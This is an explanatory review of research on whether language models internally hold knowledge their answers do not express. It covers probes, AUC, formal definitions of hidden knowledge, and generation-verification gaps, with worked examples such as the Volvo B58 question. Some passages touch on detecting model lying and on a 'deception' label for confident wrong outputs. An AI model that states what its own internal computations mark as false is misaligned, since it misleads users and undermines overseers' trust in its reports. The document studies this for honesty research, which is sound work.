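# Evidence that language models internally know more than they state

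## The claim and the tools used to test it

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and uses those probabilities to produce an answer. Sometimes the answer is wrong even though other measurements of the same model indicate the right one. Researchers often describe such a model as "knowing more than it says", and since about 2022 they have tried to work out when that description is accurate.

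*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that wrongly answers the question "Is Sting a police officer?", putting a probability of 0.70 on "yes" and 0.20 on "no". But a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes internally gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

The model may have known better, but the classifier had also learned from many labelled questions and answers, and the model had no such practice. The model may instead have been unsure, so that 0.70 overstated its confidence, or the classifier may do better on questions like this one and worse on others. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements in two small, older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, into roughly these categories. Most disagreements came up where the classifier or the model was uncertain. They used the label "deception", without any claim about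 intent, for cases where both were confident and the classifier was right. These cases appeared in significant numbers on only one of three datasets, where the classifier also made many errors of its own.

A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence would come from a method that ranks the right answer above plausible wrong answers across many questions, without itself supplying the missing knowledge.

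### Three claims under one phrase

The mildest version of the claim is that a model recognises an answer it cannot produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, contrast "What is the capital of France?" with "Is Paris the capital of France?". They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could supply them, and for a while their judgements could be well above chance while their own answers were almost never right. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. This is usually called the generation-verification gap. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones. The knowledge is also not hidden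 in a strict sense, because the model outputs the correct verdict when asked.

A stronger claim is that the model's internal computations rank the right answer first even when its output does not. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 answers per question from Mistral-7b-instruct and used a classifier on the model's internal activations to choose among them. On trivia questions where the model did not consistently prefer the right answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. Such a gain is weaker evidence if the classifier is compared only with the one answer the model happened to give, which is fairly easy to beat. "Hidden knowledge", as the term is now used, requires the classifier to also beat everything that can be extracted from the model's outputs and output probabilities.

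Another claim, the one closest to describing lying, is that a model states something its own internal computations mark as false. Lie detection for language models depends on this claim. It differs from the claim that a model has the right answer available because knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out*. For example, a model might register that Sting is not a police officer without knowing what Sting does for a living.

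### From text to hidden states and back

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, using that token and the ones before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state or activation. LLaMA-2 7B, one of the models examined in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token question therefore produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers.

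A token's state doesn't depend on later tokens, so the state at the end of a question is the same whatever answer follows. To see how a model processes a particular answer, a researcher has to add the answer to the question and read the states at the answer's tokens. Duan and colleagues did this with pairs of correct and false answers, such as "Nothing happens" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach" to a question about eating watermelon seeds. On average, the final hidden state was further from the state at the end of the question after a correct answer than after a false one.

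To produce text, the model uses the last layer's state at the latest token to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. When only two answers matter, say YES and NO, the difference between their logits is enough to compare them. If YES has a logit of 3 and NO a logit of 1, this logit margin is 2, and YES is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as NO. YES is the more probable answer whenever the margin is above zero.

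The next step is to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax, and raising it makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn.

Either procedure can produce a false statement that the model would rate as unlikely if given the whole statement. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses Pluto as an example. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a natural choice, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet. But few true endings remain after "smallest", and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. Probability can also be split among different wordings of a correct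 answer. If three correct wordings have a probability of 0.2 each and one wrong answer has 0.4, the single most probable answer is wrong even though the correct wordings total 0.6.

Training shapes all of these numbers in two phases. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, true or not. In post-training, they adjust it with example answers and human ratings, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) note in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the ratings apply only to the answer and that nothing in the process directly supervises the hidden states. The information in the hidden states could in principle come to differ from what the answer states.

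*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provides some older evidence on how far post-training distorts a model's outputs. It found that the probabilities of an RLHF-trained model matched its real accuracy very poorly, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. In that model, at least, the training seems to have exaggerated the differences between scores more than it changed their order.

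### Probes, AUC and steering

The standard instrument for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers, since they take a reading at each layer without changing the network. For a property with two values, such as correct or incorrect, a linear probe computes

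p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe takes the hidden state h, multiplies each of its numbers by the matching weight in the list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples without changing the model. The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far a hidden state lies along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could learn the task from the labels instead of detecting what the model already represents.

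Most studies grade a probe, or any other score, by its AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that the score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Orgad and colleagues used AUC to show how much the choice of token matters. On trivia answers from Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at the last token of the whole response reached 0.71, while a probe at the last token of the answer itself ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) reached 0.85.

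AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score in the example leaves it at 0.75. Comparing an AUC with an ordinary success rate is therefore risky, because the success rate also depends on the threshold between yes and no. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a probe that separates hazardous from benign medical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the written answers of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, catch 45.1% of the hazards. It describes the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But a model could rank every case perfectly and still miss half the hazards if its threshold for flagging them were too high.

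Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered YES to every one, for an accuracy of 50%. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964, but the logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no probe, already had an AUC of 0.887. The margin ranked the conclusions well but favored YES in every case, and moving the cut-off away from zero raised accuracy to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's. The result shows that much of an apparent gap between what a model knows and what it states can already be present in its output scores. It may not carry over to remembered facts, because the model was given the premises of each puzzle.

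The choice of pairs can also make an AUC misleading. If it compares answers to different questions, a probe can score well just by telling easy questions from hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in predicting, early in a model's reasoning, whether the final answer would be correct. Once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, though they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

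Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Steering tests more directly whether the model uses it. Researchers change the hidden states during a run, for instance by adding a multiple of the direction w, and see whether the output changes. Inference-Time Intervention, an early steering method, made answers more truthful.

### Early results, 2022 to 2025

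Most of the early experiments used models far weaker than current ones, and they matter now mainly for their methods. In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to write criticisms of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). They found no clear sign that the models' written criticism was catching up with their ability to tell flawed summaries from good ones, and concluded that even large models might have relevant knowledge they did not put into words.

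A month later Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, had models grade their own answers. They showed a model the question again with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and called the probability it put on "True" P(True). Their largest model's answers, from 52 billion parameters, were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above one half than they were in general.

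In December 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe with no labels at all. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and looked for a direction in the hidden states that gave the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with the smallest possible value of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

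The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' recalibrated outputs. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this result comes from a single model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the method picks out whichever feature stands out most once the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, and that this feature need not be knowledge.

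In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell again used labelled statements, but with a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They trained it on true and false statements about five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth. It averaged 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on another. On sentences the weaker model wrote, accuracy was only 56% to 64%, and adjusting the cut-off raised it to 71% at best. These results fall well short of showing that a model is lying, as the paper's title implies.

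These studies had no shared standard for deciding when a model knows more than it states. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues supplied a formal definition that compares an internal score for candidate answers with every score obtainable from the output probabilities. By their measurements, three open models had on average 40% more knowledge internally than their outputs showed.

### The order of work

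Researchers testing the claim on a new model first have to define "know", because the size of the gap depends on the definition. They should then measure the outputs thoroughly by drawing many samples, recording their probabilities, and asking the model to judge each candidate answer. Knowledge that appears in these measurements is not hidden. Researchers should train a probe on the hidden states only after this step, and then check whether it has picked up the wording of the answers or the difficulty of the questions. If a gap remains, they still need to find its cause, because a misplaced threshold requires a different fix from a fact the model has stored but cannot retrieve, or a correct answer it drops because a user objects.

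## Defining knowledge so that a gap can be measured

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask once and check the answer. According to *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), much early research did roughly this, counting a model as knowing the fact if it completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But the same model may complete a reworded version of the sentence with "Hamburg", and sampling adds more variation. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, especially when there are few options. Gekhman and colleagues point out that there are only about 200 capitals to guess from, but billions of possible spouses.

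A single answer is also not enough to measure a gap, because a gap is the difference between two numbers on the same scale, one computed from the model's outputs and one from its hidden states.

### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman and colleagues get both numbers by scoring the same candidate answers in different ways. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris), and build these sets from it:

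- Q, the question set, has every way of asking for the object, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?".
- Ã, the plausible answers, has every name for anything of the same type as the object, in this case cities.
- A, the correct answers, is the part of Ã that names the object: "Paris", "The city of Paris" and so on.
- Ω has every pair made of one correct answer and one plausible incorrect answer, such as ("Paris", "London").

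A scoring function S takes a question q and a candidate answer and returns a number computed from the model. The score for one question is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

K_q = (number of pairs (a, ã) in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs in Ω).

K is the average of K_q over the questions in Q. Full knowledge, K*, is 1 if K equals 1, meaning that S orders every pair correctly under every phrasing, and 0 otherwise. K is similar to AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question, so distinguishing easy questions from hard ones doesn't raise K.

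K always depends on the choice of S. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

average K (internal) > highest average K of any external score + Δ.

The margin Δ excludes differences that could be due to chance. In practice, Gekhman and colleagues used a significance test at the 5% level. If the internal score comes from a probe, the probe's training data must not include the fact being tested, because the probe could have learned the answer from that data.

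To show hidden knowledge, researchers need only one good internal score, but it has to beat every possible external score, and nobody can try them all. Gekhman and colleagues tried three. A finding of hidden knowledge is therefore provisional, because someone may later find a better way to score answers from the output probabilities.

To estimate these sets, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to each question, and had a second model mark them as correct or incorrect. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. Sampling gives wrong answers that the model is likely to give, and these are a harder test than companies or people picked at random. To save computation, the researchers used only one phrasing per question, so their values of K don't measure robustness to rewording, which the definition requires.

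### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

One question they asked Google's Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Three of the four scores are external: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The fourth is a linear probe.

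| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
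| Pairs won by "Volvo Buses" | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pairs won by "Volvo" | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above everything except "BMW" and puts "Volvo Buses" last, so it gets three of the eight pairs right. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which penalises long answers. The length adjustment corrects for this by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens. Here the adjustment raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, so the score gets one more pair wrong.

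P(True) does much better. "Volvo Buses" outscores "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", and "Volvo" outscores the last two of these, which makes five correctly ordered pairs. But "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both score 0.980, and that pair counts as a failure because K requires the correct answer to score strictly higher. If ties counted as successes, a score that gave every candidate the same number would have a perfect K despite carrying no information, whereas under the strict rule its K is 0. AUC, as usually computed, gives half credit for a tie, which would raise P(True) to 0.6875, still well below the probe.

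The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so both K and K* are 1. K measures only the order, so it can be 1 even when the probe isn't confident. Here the probe's highest score is 0.465, so a yes-or-no classifier that used these scores with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six candidates, including the right ones.

The result also depends on which candidates are in the list. With only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have a K of 1 and there would be no gap. A single labelling error can also flip K*. If the judge had marked "BMW engines" as correct, there would be nine pairs and the probe would get eight of them right. K would fall only to 0.89, but K* would drop from 1 to 0. Gekhman and colleagues use K as their main measure for this reason.

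### Encoded and known

Many models are available only through a service that returns text, and K is hard to compute for them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define knowledge purely by what a model writes. They take facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. They put each question to the model eight times, have another model grade the responses, and compute a question grade

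g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses).

The grade excludes responses that are only partly right or impossible to grade. For example, three correct responses, one incorrect response and four excluded responses give a grade of 0.75, or three out of four.

A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that resemble the text the model probably learned it from. One is the Wikipedia passage cut off just before Paterson's name, for the model to continue. The other has the same passage but ends in a direct question, because chat models don't always continue a text in the expected way.

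A model *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for each of four questions asked without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. The other two name the bassist and ask for the band.

A correct answer to "any" one prompt counts as encoding because the name doesn't appear in the passage, so a model that supplies it has most likely stored it, even if it fails on another prompt. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from context. When they test encoding, they also don't allow thinking, meaning intermediate text written before the answer, since a model might use it to work out a fact it had never stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. Knowledge requires correct answers to "every" prompt because it should survive a change of wording or direction. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) makes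 a similar distinction between knowing that Paris is France's capital and remembering one exact sentence that says so.

The threshold of 0.5 means that a model has to be right more often than wrong, so with eight gradable responses it needs at least five correct ones. Raising the threshold counts fewer facts as known, but the researchers report that their main conclusions hold even at 0.99, which requires all eight responses to be correct.

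Encoding a fact requires passing at least one of two prompts, while knowing it requires passing all four, so the definitions alone produce some gap. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others. It would then encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), although no prompt was harder than any other. Successes on the same fact are surely correlated, so the real effect is smaller. There is also direct evidence that the gap has another cause, since 12 of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, while rewording had no significant effect on success rates.

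Other papers use the same words differently. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) calls a fact "known" if at least one prompt elicits it, which is much closer to what Calderon and colleagues call "encoded". *KScope* (2025) classifies knowledge by the set of answers a model's responses support. If the set contains only the right answer, the knowledge is consistent and correct, and if it contains every option, the knowledge is absent. *KScope* has separate categories for a set that mixes the right answer with some wrong ones, a set of several wrong answers, and a single wrong answer. This distinguishes absent knowledge from a consistently wrong answer, whereas the rule of four questions would count both as "not known".

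### What a limited observer can predict

Another approach measures how well someone could predict the truth from the hidden states. The problem is that a sufficiently clever observer could always do it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted coded messages. In standard information theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to a reader without that power. Likewise, the hidden states for a logic puzzle contain its solution in the trivial sense that they contain the puzzle, from which a clever enough observer could work it out.

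Xu and colleagues therefore limit the observer to a fixed family of prediction rules. The usable information that X carries about Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where each H is the lowest average value of −log(probability given to the true outcome) that any rule in the family achieves, without X and with it. Take statements of which half are true. Without the hidden state, the best forecast is 0.5 every time, at a cost of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per statement. If the best linear rule gives the true label a probability of 0.9 each time, the cost falls to about 0.15 bits, and the hidden state carries 0.85 bits of usable information.

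Unlike information in the standard sense, this quantity can grow through computation, such as decrypting the messages. That fits what happens inside a model. In the logic task that Villuri and colleagues gave to Qwen3-0.6B, a probe's AUC rose from at most 0.60 in the first few layers to about 0.95 by layer 16, although the later layers received no new text.

Villuri and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a property at a given layer as the degree to which a linear observer can predict the property from that layer's hidden state. They define the model's expression of the property as the degree to which an observer can predict it from the answer. They estimate both with AUC. For the model that answered YES to every puzzle, the gap between the probe and the emitted word is 0.46. Gekhman and colleagues would also count the logit margin as an output, which shrinks the gap to about 0.08.

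An observer's success may also be weak evidence about the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states for a question whether it would answer correctly, then did the same with other models' hidden states. They count only the advantage of a model's own states as "privileged knowledge". On the full test sets, most models had little or no such advantage, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

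### One fact, three verdicts

These definitions can give very different results, as the Volvo question shows. Gemma answers "BMW" about three times in four and "Volvo" about once in eighty, so its grade on the question is close to zero. By Calderon and colleagues' definition, it therefore doesn't know the fact, whatever happens on the other three questions. It might still encode the fact, if it could complete a passage about the bus with the right name, but Gekhman and colleagues did not run that test. By their own measure, the probe shows full knowledge of the fact, but none of the external scores does.

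The observer-based definition uses an AUC over many trials, so it cannot determine whether a model knows a single fact. Even a high AUC would not show how the probe ranked these six names. The probe's score of 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" could also be lower than its scores for wrong answers to other questions, which would reduce an AUC computed across questions but would not change K.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. A model that names Bobby Paterson most of the time and passes the other three questions knows the fact by the behavioural definition. Its K* from answer probabilities could still be 0, because a less common wording of the name might be less probable than a wrong answer.

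The definitions also differ in what they require of a researcher. The behavioural tests need text from the model and a passage it has probably seen in training, and a full run on a leading model costs about $500. External scores need the probabilities of chosen answers, which most commercial services don't provide. Internal scores and linear observers need the model's hidden states and labelled examples to train on.

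What counts as hidden is unsettled. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that appears hidden consists of encoded facts that the right prompt would bring out. The definition of an external score doesn't specify which prompts are allowed. If it covers the probability of an answer after a helpful passage, some facts that look hidden when the model sees only the question would no longer count as hidden.

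### Related facts and reasons

None of these definitions tests whether a model also knows what follows from a fact. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. The strictest definition they consider requires a model to believe the fact, everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the strict definition. It passes a looser one that allows rules of thumb, because almost no mammals lay eggs.

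The definitions also don't cover how a model arrives at an answer. But in a survey of 105 people, mainly philosophers and computer scientists, Fierro and colleagues found the most support for a definition of knowledge that requires a belief to come from aiming at the truth; 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. K can't detect when a model ranks answers correctly for the wrong reason. In the Volvo example, both correct candidates contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question, and none of the incorrect ones do. A score that favoured candidates sharing a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right.

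## Comparing what a model can produce with what it can recognise

The generation-verification gap is the easiest to measure because the test doesn't require hidden states or output probabilities. A researcher asks the model a question and marks its answer, then shows it a right answer and a wrong one separately, asking each time whether the answer is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) describes a simpler version in which the model judges only its own answer. This version measures consistency more than knowledge, because a model passes whenever it labels its own answer correct, even if the answer is wrong.

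Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for several things. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it, which psychologists have long studied in people. A computational gap arises where a solution is harder to find than to check, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between preferring good writing and being able to write it. Only a factual gap is direct evidence about stored knowledge, because a model can check a finished sudoku from the grid without having stored the solution.

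### Correcting for a model that says yes to everything

Davidson and colleagues define a model's generative utility, U_G, as the average probability that it produces the correct answer. For verdicts, they assume that a share α of the candidates people propose is false, and compute

U_V = (1 − α) × (share of true candidates accepted) + α × (share of false candidates rejected).

A model could score well on this without knowing anything, by always giving whichever verdict is right more often. They therefore subtract what that strategy would earn:

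U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α).

Suppose a model accepts 90% of true candidates and rejects 70% of false ones. If half the candidates are false, U_V is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, which is 0.3 higher than the score for accepting every candidate (0.5). If only one candidate in ten is false, U_V rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88, but this is 0.02 lower than the score for accepting every candidate (0.9). In the second case, a user would do slightly better to ignore the model's verdicts and accept everything.

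Some gaps don't reflect missing knowledge, because a model has to settle on one answer when it produces but can accept many when it judges. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A model should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but there is no reason to expect it to say both equally often. Likewise, a model asked for a noble gas may often name helium and hardly ever oganesson, while accepting both. To correct for this, Rodriguez and colleagues take the log probability of an answer and subtract its log probability when the prompt asks for an *incorrect* answer. Common wordings tend to be probable in both cases, so much of their advantage cancels out.

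### How training opens and closes the gap

The origin of a factual gap is hard to study in ordinary models because outsiders can't count how often a given fact appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore used 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. With ten sentences about each fact, they had 1,500 sentences, on which they trained a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The sentences included no questions, so they gave the models no practice at producing or recognising the answers.

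After each pass through the training sentences, the researchers asked the model for the cure and had it judge candidate answers. They asked both "is the answer correct?" and "is the answer incorrect?", so that a tendency to agree would not raise its score. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check whether the model had merely learned to accept the name. Accuracy on these control questions stayed close to its level before training.

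Verification improved before generation in all eight models. The gap between the two abilities usually closed as both approached their ceiling, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended. Developers normally track a model's progress by its training loss, but the loss could fall steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that producing a name is a larger task than giving a verdict. The model only has to choose between two words to give a verdict, but it has to get every token of a name right. If a name has four tokens and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right, it produces the whole name only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

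The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A gap can therefore mean that a model has half learned a fact or half forgotten one, and the test can't distinguish the two.

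In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned the original answers and trained them further on the same sentences with every answer changed. The models switched to producing the new answer and practically stopped producing the old one, but they accepted both as correct. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It is understandable, since nothing in the training sentences marked the old answer as wrong, and real-world updates rarely do so either. It also makes a single "yes" poor evidence of knowledge. A researcher who showed one of these models only the old answer might conclude that the model secretly still believed it.

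### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To test GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, Davidson and colleagues chose records that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made false candidates by altering the true ones slightly, such as by changing an index value by up to 2% or a basketball score by up to ten points. For old and obscure events, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage, they could verify answers they could not produce, and with still more, they could do both. The models reached this last stage earliest for the share index and never fully reached it for the lottery numbers.

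For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in the remaining 18%.

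They liken asking for the score directly to a coin flip, but being right half the time is far more impressive for an exact score than for a yes-or-no verdict. A model could also judge candidates quite well just by comparing them with the score it recalls. When it recalls the right score, it gets both verdicts right. When it recalls a wrong one, it rejects both candidates and is right about one of them. A recall rate of 50% would therefore give 75% correct verdicts, compared with the 84% GPT 5.4 achieved. In general, recall alone would give an accuracy of (1 + U_G)/2, where U_G is the recall rate.

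The table applies this formula to the averages that Davidson and colleagues report for the three sets of records.

| Model | Produces the answer (U_G) | Accepts true candidates | Rejects false candidates | Correct verdicts | Expected from recall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
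| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Every model except GPT 5.4 nano is within 0.02 of what recall alone would predict, so on average these models show little sign of recognising answers they can't recall. The averages could still hide such cases, as the results for basketball games from 2013 suggest, because a tendency to say yes lowers some models' accuracy elsewhere. The experiment with invented facts is better evidence of this kind of recognition, since the models' verdicts were well above chance even though they produced almost no right answers.

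The table also shows why the correction for guessing matters. Davidson and colleagues report the size of the gap as the uncorrected difference U_V − U_G. By that measure, GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap, 0.39, although its verdicts are worse than chance. It also refused most production questions about the less covered records, while no model ever refused to give a verdict, so part of an apparent gap can come from caution about answering.

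More reasoning before the answer did not help the models recall anything. Raising GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed its rate of correct answers. It accepted more true candidates (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). Some verdicts in the lottery test had little to do with memory. One response about a 2002 draw accepted the numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts often match the record. Another treated very specific numbers from so long ago as probably fabricated.

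A further test used the Billboard Hot 100 music chart, where the right answer changes every week, to look for the multi-verse state in models. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the rank in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. GPT 5.4 made more errors with songs from earlier weeks, as would be expected if old answers persist in the model. Gemini 3 Flash made about as many errors with songs from later weeks as from earlier ones, which looks more like confusion between neighbouring dates.

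### Judging well without being able to produce

In principle, a model can be a perfect judge and still almost never produce a right answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved this for a scoring method that uses the same probabilities for both tasks. An implicit reward model gives answer y to prompt x the score

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

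where π_ref(y | x) is the answer's probability before training, π(y | x) is its probability afterwards, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more probable, however improbable it remains. The model is a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. The theorem says that this is possible even if, for every prompt,

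π(correct answers | x) ≤ π_ref(correct answers | x) × e^(δ/β).

To see this, suppose we multiply the old probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β) and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount, so correct answers end up exactly δ above incorrect ones. The total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If that factor is 10, a model that used to produce a correct answer once in a million attempts now produces one about once in 100,000, even though every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

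Razin and colleagues compared a model's ability to recognise and produce Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. With ten points, checking a route means looking up ten links, while finding one means searching through up to 3.6 million orderings. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. They then had the model write one route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none was valid.

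An explicit reward model, which computes its score from the hidden state with a linear formula much like a probe's, reached 98.0%. Both models learned to judge routes by training on labelled pairs, so their success is not evidence that Pythia could already tell valid routes from invalid ones. Each prompt contained the whole network, so the gap is also computational.

### Missing and reversed gaps

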